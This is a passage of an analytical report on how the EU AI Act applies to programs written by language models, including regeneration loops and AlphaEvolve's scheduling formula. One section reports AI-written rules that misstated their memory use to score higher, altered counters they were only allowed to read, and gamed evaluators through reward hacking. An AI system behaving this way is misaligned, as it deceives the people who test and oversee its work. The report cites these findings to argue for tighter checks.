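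This paragraph of the Act would be pointless if every AI system contained a trained model, so lawmakers must have expected some high-risk systems without one. The lender therefore cannot escape the Act merely by showing that its scorecard was not trained on data. But the paragraph reduces duties on programs that are already AI systems and does not widen the definition. Lawmakers probably had expert systems in mind, not code written by a language model.

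It is less clear how paragraph 6 applies to case B, because someone other than the lender did train a model. If that training counted, the lender would have to show that the text used to train the language model was relevant to consumer credit and representative of its applicants. It could not, because it has no access to that text.

The Act's definitions favour the lender here. Article 3(29) defines training data as data used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters", and the scorecard in case B has no such parameters. It therefore has no training data, and the data duties apply only to its test data. This is consistent with treating the scorecard as an AI system because of how it was built. On that view, the language model inferred the rule while the scorecard was being built, but nobody trained a model at that stage.

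The remaining duty is still useful because, when a model has made up a rule without seeing any loans, testing may be the first time anyone compares the rule with real borrowers. The card gives 2 points to an applicant whose income is not recorded, and a test using only complete applications would not show whether that makes sense.

The Act's definitions of training, validation and testing data are harder to apply to case C, where a search scored candidate programs on past loans. If the search only set the points in a fixed table, it fitted parameters, and the loans are training data. But if it compared programs with different structures, the loans do not clearly meet any of the definitions. The search did not obviously use them to fit learnable parameters, so they may not be training data. They are not testing data, because the Act requires testing to be an independent evaluation and the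 search had already used these loans to choose the program. The definition of validation data is close, since it covers data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, but it assumes that someone trained the system.

Read literally, the data duties might not apply to the records that most shaped the rule. That would be perverse, because any past prejudice in those records can pass into the rule. An authority could avoid this by treating the program's structure as something the search learned. A cautious lender would apply Article 10 to all the loan records it used and keep a separate set for testing.

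### Dates, older systems and fines

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system, the duty on staff knowledge and the original bans |
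| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III purposes, such as credit and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products covered by Annex I, such as lifts |

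The lender therefore has until December 2027 to meet the requirements for its scorecard. Article 86 will have little practical effect before then, because it covers only high-risk systems. The call centre cannot wait, because the ban on inferring emotions at work already applies to both old and new systems.

The European Commission's FAQ says the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026 only if someone significantly modifies them. That was the start date for Annex III purposes before the postponement. Read strictly, the FAQ would not exempt a scorecard that went live in early 2027, even though no high-risk duty applied at the time. A lender in that position should check the current wording of Article 111, which governs older systems, before relying on the FAQ.

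Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them. The Commission gives the deadline as 31 December 2030, but the Act as adopted in 2024 set it at 2 August 2030, so a benefits office would be safer planning for August.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. Breaking a ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and breaking the high-risk or transparency duties up to €15 million or 3%. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A lender that misread the definition would be fined for neglecting the duties that applied to its scorecard, not for the misreading itself. The fine could reach €60 million for a lender with a turnover of €2 billion, and €300,000 for a small lender with a turnover of €10 million.

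### Duties on the generating model

The provider of the model that generated the program has duties whether or not the program is an AI system. Large language models are usually general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires their providers to document the model, give information to companies that integrate it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

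Little of this helps the lender, because the information duty in Article 53 benefits companies that integrate the model into an AI system, and the scorecard doesn't contain the model. The lender could therefore be the provider of a high-risk AI system and have to explain how the system was designed, but have no right under that article to information about the model that designed it.

Article 25(4) might fill the gap. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools or services "used or integrated in" the system, setting out the information and technical help the provider needs. The lender used a coding tool to make the scorecard, but whether it used the tool *in* the scorecard is debatable. Recital 88 mentions help with training, testing and other development work, which favours the lender. But the recital concerns what a provider incorporates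 into its system, and no part of the coding tool is in the finished scorecard.

The coding tool is an AI system, separate from the model and the program. Mistral AI is the provider of Vibe Code, and a lender that uses it at work is a deployer. The lender's employees are not separate deployers, and the lender remains the deployer even if a freelancer uses the tool on its behalf and under its control. If the lender built a coding assistant on another company's model and released it under its own name, the lender would become the provider of that assistant.

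Using a coding assistant to write a scorecard does not make the assistant high-risk, because its purpose is still to write code. In Case E, however, the lender uses a general chatbot to judge loan applications. That changes the chatbot's purpose, so under Article 25(1) the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

Different authorities may supervise the assistant and the program. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has generally had sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, which would include a coding assistant offered by the model's maker. National authorities supervise the lender's scorecard and its use of the assistant. A national authority that wanted to know how the model produced the −13 might have to ask the AI Office for help.

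### Why AI-written code needs no mark

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their AI systems generate, so that people can detect where the content came from. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Code is text, so the duty might seem to cover coding assistants.

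In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) excludes source code from the marking requirement, defining it broadly as anything in a programming, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to run or interpret. The Commission reasons that marking exists to protect people from deception and preserve trust in information, so content does not need a mark if it is unrelated to this aim and people are not meant to interpret, verify or act on it.

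This reason fits some code better than other code. Developers often read and check programs, and a reviewer might well want to know whether a model wrote the file. But a scorecard written in Python is unlikely to mislead the public the way a fake photograph can.

The exclusion also means that an authority can't expect a program to carry a mark showing that a model generated it. Such a mark would help only a little when the program's legal status depends on its origin. A model generated the code in both case A and case B, so both files would carry the same mark, even though a person defined the rules in only one of them.

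The rules are less clear for text that comes with the code. Under the guidelines, the exclusion may cover comments and other natural-language information that form "an integral part of the source code". Suppose the assistant writes a scorecard with a comment beside each number, then explains in the chat why the scorecard deducts 13 points for a late payment. The comments probably need no mark, but the explanation is ordinary text.

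Two commentaries reached this view when the guidelines were still a draft. The law firm William Fry warns in *Part 1* (2026) that separate documentation and explanations would probably need marking. An article published by Conventus Law adds README files, the introductory notes that developers supply with a program, but says this still needed confirmation. The passage on source code in the final guidelines does not mention README files, although the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the exclusion as broadly defined.

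A narrow exception for business use could cover some of this text. It applies to strictly technical material that only a limited group of professionals inside the organisation will see, and it is not available for AI systems aimed at the public. The lender's developers might meet the condition if they keep the explanation among themselves, but not if the lender copies it into a notice for customers. The assistant's provider has the duty to mark and cannot know where each explanation will end up, so its safest course is to mark all ordinary text the assistant produces and leave the code unmarked.

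## Deciding what changes when a model keeps rewriting the rules

The coding assistant that wrote the lender's scorecard is no longer involved, and the scorecard treats applicants in June exactly as it did in January. Some developers instead keep the model in a regeneration loop, where it continues to rewrite the deployed rules. Each version may be a short, readable program with no learned component. But a lender that did this could be using a different scorecard every night, and its original assessment would describe only the first one.

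### How a regeneration loop works

Suppose a warehouse company offers its best shifts to punctual workers, meaning those who started late on no more than 2 of their last 20 shifts. A loop could rewrite that rule as follows:

1. The current rule assigns the shifts.
2. The company's computers log each decision and its results, such as late starts and shifts that nobody filled.
3. A language model receives the rule and the results, and writes new versions.
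4. A simulator replays past weeks with each version and scores it.
5. A manager approves the best version, or an automatic gate lets it through if it passes set tests.
6. The new version replaces the old one, and the logging starts again.

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Autopoiesis*, built a loop like this for data centres. It rewrites the code that shares out a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) among language models answering users' requests. Those models are learned components, but the scheduling rules are ordinary code. One function decides when to make a new plan, and another makes it. While they run, the system records recent traffic. A separate language model revises both functions and tests them on a simulated replay of that traffic, where a version scores better the less time it needs to finish the recorded work:

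$$T = t_{\text{sched}}(1)+t_{\text{serve}}(1)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}\big[t_{\text{stale}}(i)+t_{\text{reconfig}}(i)+t_{\text{serve}}(i)\big]$$

The total time for each version includes calculating the first plan and working under it. Each later plan adds the time spent working under the old plan while the program calculates the new one, the time spent switching over, and the time spent working under the new plan. The model receives this breakdown for each version. In one illustration, a revision that replanned five times instead of twice cut the total from 44.8 to 33.5 seconds, while a revision that replanned only once raised it to 50.0. The model can infer that frequent, light replanning suits the current traffic. When a version performs better than the one in use, the system loads it at its next routine check without interrupting service. Jiang and colleagues describe no human approval at any point.

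A search produced a new version of the rules in under ten minutes. On clusters of up to 64 GPUs, the loop took 34% less time on average than three existing systems with fixed rules. In one test, it cut the time spent on planning and switching by 65% while traffic was volatile, then spent 10% more time on them after traffic settled, because the model had rewritten the rules in between.

### Which loops run in production

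An earlier system, PolicySmith, covers only the writing and testing. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used it to write rules for caches, which keep copies of popular items in fast storage and have to delete something when they fill up. In each round a language model wrote 25 rules, a simulator scored them on one recorded workload, and the best two so far went into the next prompt as examples. After 20 rounds, the winner of 500 candidates began by scoring each item as

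$$\text{score} = 20n - \frac{a}{300} - \frac{s}{500}$$

where *n* is the number of requests for the item, *a* the time since the last request and *s* its size. The rule then adds or subtracts fixed amounts, such as 15 points off for an item with fewer than three requests, and the cache deletes the item with the lowest score.

Eight such searches cost about $7 in total, and each winner matched or beat 14 standard rules on the workload used to find it. The results varied on other workloads. One winner beat all the standard rules on 48% of the recordings in its collection, and another on only 14%. Rules this specialised may need replacing when conditions change. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could trigger a new search while the old rule keeps running, but they did not build the part that detects a change.

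The model also wrote 100 rules for how fast a Linux computer should send data over a network. Only 63 passed the operating system's safety check on the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. On an emulated connection, the accepted rules used from 23% to 98% of the available capacity.

None of this ran in production. The cache rules ran in a simulator, and Jiang and colleagues used sampled traffic with added fluctuations. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) find in their survey, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, that evidence on AI-written scheduling and serving rules comes largely from simulation. Of the systems they compare, only Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a reported production use, and that rule came from a one-off search.

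Companies let models propose changes to live products, subject to human review. *AURA* (2026) describes language models that diagnose problems in production recommender systems and suggest new code. The models work on a separate copy of the code, and engineers review or dismiss each suggestion, partly because a named person must answer for any change that breaks the product. Recommender systems usually contain machine learning, so this is a better example of human review than of an AI-written program without machine learning.

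### What adaptiveness adds to the definition

When a model keeps rewriting a program's rules, the system gains something close to what the Act calls adaptiveness. In paragraphs 22 and 23 of its definition guidelines, the European Commission describes this as a self-learning capacity that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may later produce a different result. The Act's definition of AI does not require adaptiveness. If it did, a neural network that stopped learning before release would fall outside the Act.

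The warehouse company therefore can't take its program outside the Act just by switching off the loop. A program also doesn't fall under the Act merely because its behaviour changes over time. For example, the insurer's manager could write a line that raises the limit of 500 by 2% every January. The same claim might then get different answers in different years, even though the program hadn't learned anything.

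A loop matters more for the other parts of the definition. The dispute over the insurer's four lines was about whether inference in the building phase is enough. In a loop, a model infers new rules during the use phase, from the results of the program's own decisions. If the model is part of the system, that probably meets even the stricter reading, which requires the deployed system itself to infer. The loop also weakens the insurer's best defence, which is that classical heuristics are excluded because they apply predefined rules. It is hard to call a rule predefined when the model may change it in response to tonight's results.

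A model can keep rewriting a program without changing its rules. If a benefits office had a model rewrite its calculator every night only to make it faster, people would still define all the rules. The office could check that the rules hadn't changed by running the old and new versions on the same cases.

### Whether the model now belongs to the system

Whether the model in a loop belongs to the system depends on how the new code gets into use.

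Suppose that each December a model proposes a new version of the warehouse company's rule based on the year's results, and a manager studies it, tests it and decides whether to install it. The model cannot change the running program and is only a tool for making the next version, as the coding assistant was for the lender. The program may still be an AI system because of how the model produced the rule, since the manager approved the rule but did not define it. But the program is not adaptive in the Commission's sense, because a person replaces one fixed version with another.

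If a model rewrites the rule every night and the new version goes live when it passes automatic tests, the model is better seen as part of the system. The company has put into service a system that changes its own rules, and no person decides on any particular change. Jiang and colleagues call the rewriting process an "always-on component" of their system.

The company could object that the model never assigns a shift, and that the program would keep using its last rule if the model's supplier went out of business. Both points are also true of a spam filter that retrains every night on the emails its users report. The retraining software never sorts mail, and the filter would keep working if the retraining stopped. If that made the retraining software a separate system, the filter could never be adaptive, because its learning would always happen in the other system.

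The case for including the model is even stronger if it rewrites the rule after every batch of 50 shifts, because one worker's late start can then change the rule for a colleague on the same day. With a batch of one, the model would write a new rule for each worker, almost like the agent that writes a new program for each asylum applicant.

How often the model rewrites the rules therefore matters less than whether a person really decides on each replacement. A yearly rewrite that was installed automatically would differ from the nightly loop only in frequency. A manager who accepted new code every morning without reading it would add little to the automatic tests. The definition guidelines do not discuss such loops, so an authority could apply a different criterion.

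Including the model would also help a company with a nightly loop because the company, unlike the lender, could probably claim the information about the model that Article 53 guarantees to companies that integrate one.

### When a rewrite is a substantial modification

The European Commission says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the evolution of an AI system has no legal implications in principle. It adds that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such changes in their risk management, and that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment.

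Article 3(23) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Many rewrites would not meet this test. Even an unplanned rewrite that raised the limit from two late starts to three would not be substantial if accuracy and fairness stayed within the company's declared levels. A version that counted sick days would probably affect compliance, because it could disadvantage disabled workers. A version that also ranked people for dismissal would change the system's purpose.

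The warehouse company would carry out a new assessment itself, as the lender does for its scorecard, but it would still have to recheck the requirements and update the technical file. It could manage this once a year, but hardly every night. If the company had bought the program and added the loop itself, a substantial modification would also make it the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

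The Commission's answer assumes that the evolving system was an AI system from the start. But a manager might write the shift rule herself, have a model translate it into Python, and only later add a nightly loop in which a model revises the rule. Her program would be ordinary software until a model first changed the rule. It could then become a high-risk AI system with no earlier assessment to update, so the company would need to complete a full assessment before that first change went live.

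A company would also struggle to claim the exemption for high-risk systems already in use if a model can replace the program's decision rule every night.

### Approving code that nobody has written yet

When a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not treat changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

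The allowance probably extends to an automatic loop, even though the language model's parameters stay the same. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, and replacing the decision code does that. The yearly rewrite fits less well because a manager makes the change. Even so, if the company plans for the change in the original assessment, it is not a substantial modification under Article 3(23).

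The harder problem is that the company cannot describe code that does not exist yet. Read strictly, "determined in advance" would then rule out every loop. It would also rule out any neural network that keeps learning, since nobody can list its future parameters, and the allowance would have almost nothing left to cover. So it must be enough to fix the limits within which the system may change. For the shift program, the company might specify that every version must:

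- read only a worker's late starts, shifts worked and qualifications
- return a priority score from 0 to 100 and do nothing else
- predict late starts at least as well as the version the company first assessed
- keep the difference between men's and women's chances of a good shift below 5 percentage points
- give a different result from the first assessed version for no more than 10% of workers

The last condition has to use the assessed version as its baseline. If the gate compared each version only with the previous night's and allowed 2% of results to change, then after 30 nights the results could differ from the assessed version's for 60% of workers without any version failing.

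Software can enforce some limits before a rule runs. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind PolicySmith, lets the model write only a small function that ranks options or returns a number. The model must write it in Anvil, a restricted programming language that leaves out features such as unlimited loops and direct access to memory. Every valid Anvil program therefore finishes and cannot corrupt memory, provided the trusted code it calls is also safe. The restrictions did not reduce performance. In a simulated test of when to rent cheap cloud computers that the supplier can withdraw at any moment, the best restricted rule saved 1.7 times as much money as the best rule from an unrestricted search.

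The unrestricted searches also show that tests alone are a weak check. Some AI-written cache rules reported using 16 bytes of extra data per item when they used up to 40, so they stored more than the cache was supposed to hold and scored higher as a result. Of ten rules written by a coding agent, four changed counters that they were only allowed to read, and one contained a memory error that the tests never triggered. Dwivedula and colleagues rely on the restricted language because they consider manual review impractical when models produce rules on this scale.

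Anvil's guarantees don't cover fairness. A rule could give every worker over 50 the worst shifts and still finish on time and leave memory intact. Limiting the inputs helps, but a model can derive new factors from permitted inputs. If the record of late starts includes dates, the model could count only late starts on school days and so single out parents. The company would have to restrict how rules may combine data as well as which data they may read.

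Reusing the same test cases would create another problem. A nightly search with 500 candidates would score 182,500 rules a year, so some rules would pass by luck, and the cases would no longer provide an independent check. Shen and colleagues report that evolved rules can overfit the evaluator, and that several studies encountered reward hacking, in which a program gets a good score without doing the job properly. The company would need to keep adding cases that the search has never used.

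Even new cases can mislead, because the program helps to create them. A worker with low priority may get shifts that start at 5 a.m., before the first bus, and so arrive late more often. When the model next rewrites the rules, those late arrivals will appear to justify the low score. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. Replaying the logs would not reveal the problem, because the worker really did arrive late. The company could assign some shifts at random and compare how often the same workers are late on those shifts and on the ones the program assigns.

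A provider can therefore approve code before it is written, but only if the limits on what the model can change are tight enough. A document that allowed any change that improved the score would describe a procedure without specifying the changes. An assessor should be able to conclude from the limits alone that every permitted version would meet the Act's requirements. That seems feasible when only one threshold can change, between two and four late starts, but it would be very difficult when a loop can rewrite the whole program.

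### Recording which version made a decision

If a worker asks in September why she lost a shift in March, a company with a nightly loop may have replaced the rule about 180 times since then. The current code may give a different answer, and so may the code from the day before or after. The company needs to know exactly which version handled her case, so every decision should carry a version label:

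```
time:          2028-03-14 06:02:11
worker:        4471
late_starts:   3 of 20
rule_version:  a91f07
result:        no priority
```

The label can be a fingerprint, a short string that a computer calculates from the file and its settings. In practice, the fingerprint changes whenever either of them does. A timestamp alone is less reliable, because a version can take effect after the model finishes writing it. In Jiang and colleagues' system, for example, new code waits in shared storage until the running program next checks for it. A company with several servers might also have two versions in use at once.

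Some rules depend on more than the current input. The PolicySmith cache rule also uses a list of recently deleted items, so two identical requests can get different scores. To reproduce a decision from a program like this, the company would also need that stored information and the starting value used to generate any random numbers.

For each version, the company should keep the full code and settings, along with a production record like the one for any generated program. With a loop, that record should also show:

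- which earlier version the new one came from
- the name and version of the generating model, and the results it received
- the tests, simulator and limits in force that night
- who or what approved the new version, and when it went live and stopped

The earlier version matters because later versions can inherit its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues start each new search from the best programs of the previous one, which cut search time by 79% on average in most of their tests. An error the model introduced in March could therefore still be present in September, and the company would have to find every version that inherited it.

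The automatic logs that Article 12 requires must cover events that help to identify a substantial modification. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, as deployers must, and Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months may be too short if a worker complains in September about a decision made in early March. The code takes up little space, since 365 versions of 10 kilobytes each come to less than 4 megabytes. The decision logs will be larger and contain personal data, so the company can't keep them forever. It should set a period that covers the time workers have to bring a claim, and occasionally test the records by running an old case through the stored version of the code that decided it and checking that the result is the same.

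## Classifying heuristics that AI discovered for production infrastructure

The warehouse company is imaginary, but Google has used a rule that an AI search discovered to help decide which machine in its data centres should take each computing job. The rule is a single formula with no learned component. Google has published the formula and the search method, so anyone can try to classify the rule under the AI Act.

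### How the search works

Google DeepMind's first system of this kind was FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described it in the journal *Nature*. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

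1. It picks two programs from its database, favouring high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first.
2. A language model continues the series by writing a third version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program on test problems. It discards programs that take too long or return invalid answers, and scores the rest.
4. Each program that works goes into the database with its score and can appear in later prompts.

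FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations called islands, so that one early success does not take over the search. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. It also favours shorter programs. The language model never changes, so all the progress comes from selection among roughly a million samples.

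One of the tests was bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. The search began with a standard rule, best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. If an item of size 40 arrives and two bins have 45 and 70 units free, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 5 that may never be filled. The rules that FunSearch found usually chose the emptier bin in such cases, and used the fullest one only if the item fitted very tightly. On the largest simulated test, with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 0.03% more. The gain was much smaller on the set with the fewest items, where the excess fell from 5.81% to 5.30%.

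*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more powerful successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language. Users mark the code it may change, and the model proposes replacements for particular passages. Thousands of samples are enough, and each test can run for hours. The method still needs a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

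### The formula that places Google's jobs

Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, and no other job can then use that memory. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was using at the time and arrived at this one:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room:

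| Free before the job | *c* | *m* | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 cores, 48 GB |
| 5 cores, 20 GB | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.6 | 1 core, 4 GB |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 | 0 cores, 48 GB |

The third machine scores worst because the job would leave 48 GB of memory with no processor to use it. Most of that penalty comes from the two fractions in the formula, which add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they are not.

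A reader can see within a few minutes that this formula treats processor capacity and memory alike and does not depend on who submitted the job. The formula would also divide by zero for a job with a memory request of zero, so other code has to prevent that.

The formula doesn't show why its four terms have equal weight, or which alternatives the search rejected. It also contains no sign that AlphaEvolve tailored it to Google's workloads, so another company could copy it and get worse results. The variable names in the published code are misleading too, because *c* and *m* are called "residuals", which suggests what is left over, when they are the shares that the job would use up. An engineer could have written the formula by hand, and it has no odd cut-offs like 487.5, so an investigator who found it without its history would have no reason to suspect that it came from a search.

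### What Google measured, and why it chose code

AlphaEvolve scored candidates in a simulator built from past records of Google's workloads and capacity. Google's researchers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and installed it in all of Google's data centres. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after the change confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025. These figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them.

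Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to place the jobs. It chose the code because the code performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The white paper gives no figures for this comparison. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already made a similar case for code, noting that neural networks usually need special hardware and are hard to verify against a specification. Google also limited the damage a bad formula could do. Borg first identifies the machines that can run a job, and the formula only ranks those machines, so a mistake could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

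Google reports several other changes from the same period:

- AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller blocks. The rule made an important piece of code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average than one designed by experts, and cut total training time by 1%. The search worked on half of the matrix shapes collected from users, and the researchers used the other half for testing.
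- It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future Google AI chip. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly. Other design software independently found the same saving later in the process, so the chip might have had it anyway.
- It made one version of FlashAttention, a routine used in language models, 32% faster. Human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input.

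A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported further uses. With a better rule for merging stored files, Google's Spanner database wrote 20% less extra data. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for caches in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. The post comes from a company that sells AlphaEvolve and gives much less detail on methods than the white paper.

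Organizations other than Google, such as a transport authority or an electricity company, could now run this kind of search. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to business customers, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source systems that work in a similar way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

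### Is the scheduling formula an AI system?

Article 3(1) requires a system to infer "how to generate outputs". A diagram in the AlphaEvolve white paper divides the work in almost the same terms, with a human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?". If inference in the building phase is enough, as seems likely, the formula is a clearer case than the insurer's figure of 500, because the simulator scored every scheduling candidate on records of real workloads, while the insurer's model was given no claims data.

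It is hard to argue that human beings alone defined the rule, because nobody at Google specified the four terms of the formula. Google could reply that people contributed a great deal by writing the scoring function, supplying the starting rule and deciding which machines the formula could rank. Defining a goal can also be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it to valid solutions. But all this work goes into stating what a good answer looks like, rather than choosing the formula's terms.

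The exclusion for classical heuristics covers methods that need no prior learning from data. Bin packing is a textbook use of such heuristics, and best fit surely qualifies, because people devised it and it works without any past data. The evolved rules look just like best fit and run in the same way, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that they evolved their bin-packing rule on a "training set", and they call the result "the learned heuristic". Researchers' vocabulary doesn't settle a legal question, but here it accurately describes how the rule was produced.

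Google's best argument is that the exclusion for systems that improve mathematical optimisation applies. Placing jobs on machines is an established optimisation problem, and the European Commission's example of allocating satellite bandwidth also involves sharing scarce capacity. The Commission also accepts learned heuristics as aids. However, the exclusion covers improvements in computing performance, not in how a system makes decisions, and the formula helps decide where each job goes. The formula also replaces an earlier heuristic, whereas the Commission's examples speed up a fuller calculation. An authority could reasonably decide either way.

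The answer is easier for some of Google's other results, because they leave the output unchanged:

| Result | What the search changed | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Which machine runs a job | Open to dispute |
| Matrix multiplication | How the computer divides up the work | Probably excluded as optimisation |
| Chip circuit | The number of bits, with the same results | Not an AI system |
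| Spanner database | When and how it merges stored files | Probably excluded as optimisation |
| Delivery routes | The order of stops | Open to dispute |

The circuit is the simplest case. It still does the arithmetic that people specified, so the search changed only how the chip carries it out. The classification of the matrix rule is slightly less certain, because multiplying matrices is not in itself an optimisation method, but the rule affects only speed. These answers apply only to the AI-written parts, since code that speeds up a language model is still part of a system that runs one.

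Google DeepMind's work on electricity grids does not belong in the table because the finished product is a neural network, not a generated program. The network looks for workable settings for a power grid, and AlphaEvolve improved it so that the share of cases in which it found them rose from 14% to over 88%. The network still runs when someone uses the system, so the system has a learned component no matter how much of the surrounding code AlphaEvolve wrote.

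If Google had chosen deep reinforcement learning for Borg, its scheduler would have contained a neural network, and the case for calling it an AI system would have been stronger. Google had good engineering reasons to prefer code, but they concern the form of the finished rule, not how it was developed.

### Why the answer hardly matters for Google

A large cloud data centre can count as critical digital infrastructure, which is on the Act's high-risk list, but an AI system in this category is high-risk only if it is intended to be used as a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Its draft guidance excludes systems that optimise a network or predict its load, because they have no direct safety function. Borg's formula is much closer to these systems, so Google would have almost no extra duties even if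 an authority decided that the formula was an AI system.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes two more limits. To be a safety component, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes software that only improves performance, efficiency or cost. The system would also be high-risk under this heading only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive on essential services.

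### The same kind of rule at a road junction

Suppose a city uses an evolutionary search to control its traffic lights. A simulator replays recorded traffic and gives a higher score to rules that reduce the total time people spend waiting. The winning rule calculates a priority for each direction, including the pedestrian crossing, and gives the next green light to the highest:

$$\text{priority} = n + \frac{w}{20}$$

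Here *n* is the number of vehicles or pedestrians waiting and *w* is the longest wait so far, in seconds. Anyone can read this rule, and it sounds fair. But if the main road always has 12 newly arrived vehicles, a lone pedestrian gets a green light only when

$$1 + \frac{w}{20} > 12, \quad\text{that is, } w > 220$$

The pedestrian would have to wait almost four minutes. In the simulator she waits, and the rule gets a good score because one person's wait adds little to the total delay. On a real street, she might give up and cross on red.

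The program's classification depends first on how it counts road users. If cameras do this with a neural network, the system has a learned component, and the city can hardly argue that it is ordinary software. If the program instead uses push buttons and wire loops under the road, no learned component is running, but the priority rule still came from a search scored on recorded traffic. The optimisation exclusion is a weaker defence here than it was for Google, because the rule decides who goes and who waits rather than speeding up a computation. The program is therefore probably still an AI system.

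Its purpose is also listed in Annex III, which covers safety components in the management of road traffic. The European Commission says that a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly has a direct impact on road safety.

The city has a serious objection to this. Traffic lights can have a separate safety device, designed by engineers, that stops conflicting directions from getting a green light at the same time. If this city's lights have one, the searched rule only chooses among safe options, much as Google's formula ranks only machines that can run the job. The Commission has accepted similar reasoning for a system that forecasts electricity demand, which it treats as having no direct safety function because other systems handle safety. It takes the same view of a maintenance tool for gas pipelines.

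The traffic examples are closer to the city's case, though, and less favourable. One describes a control system that gives some road users priority over others. The dangers the Commission lists if it fails include gridlock, blocked ambulances and more accidents at busy junctions. A device that prevents conflicting green lights would not prevent gridlock or blocked ambulances, and it would not help a pedestrian who has waited four minutes. The city's rule also acts directly on the lights, unlike a demand forecast. The city should assume that its program is high-risk.

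It could still escape if it is not a critical entity, but relying on this would be unwise. Recital 55, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, cites the directive on critical entities only to define critical *digital* infrastructure, and lists road traffic separately. A court could conclude that the Commission has added a condition for roads that the Act does not contain.

If the program is high-risk, installing it before the duties start would only delay the city's obligation to comply. According to McCann FitzGerald, public authorities must make such older systems compliant by 2 August 2030. The city would have to document how the search produced the rule and test the rule against risks that the simulator's score left out, such as pedestrians who lose patience. It might add a maximum wait of 90 seconds, a human-written rule that would override the one the search found. A pedestrian would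 have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which does not cover critical infrastructure.

### Power grids and the meaning of "safety component"

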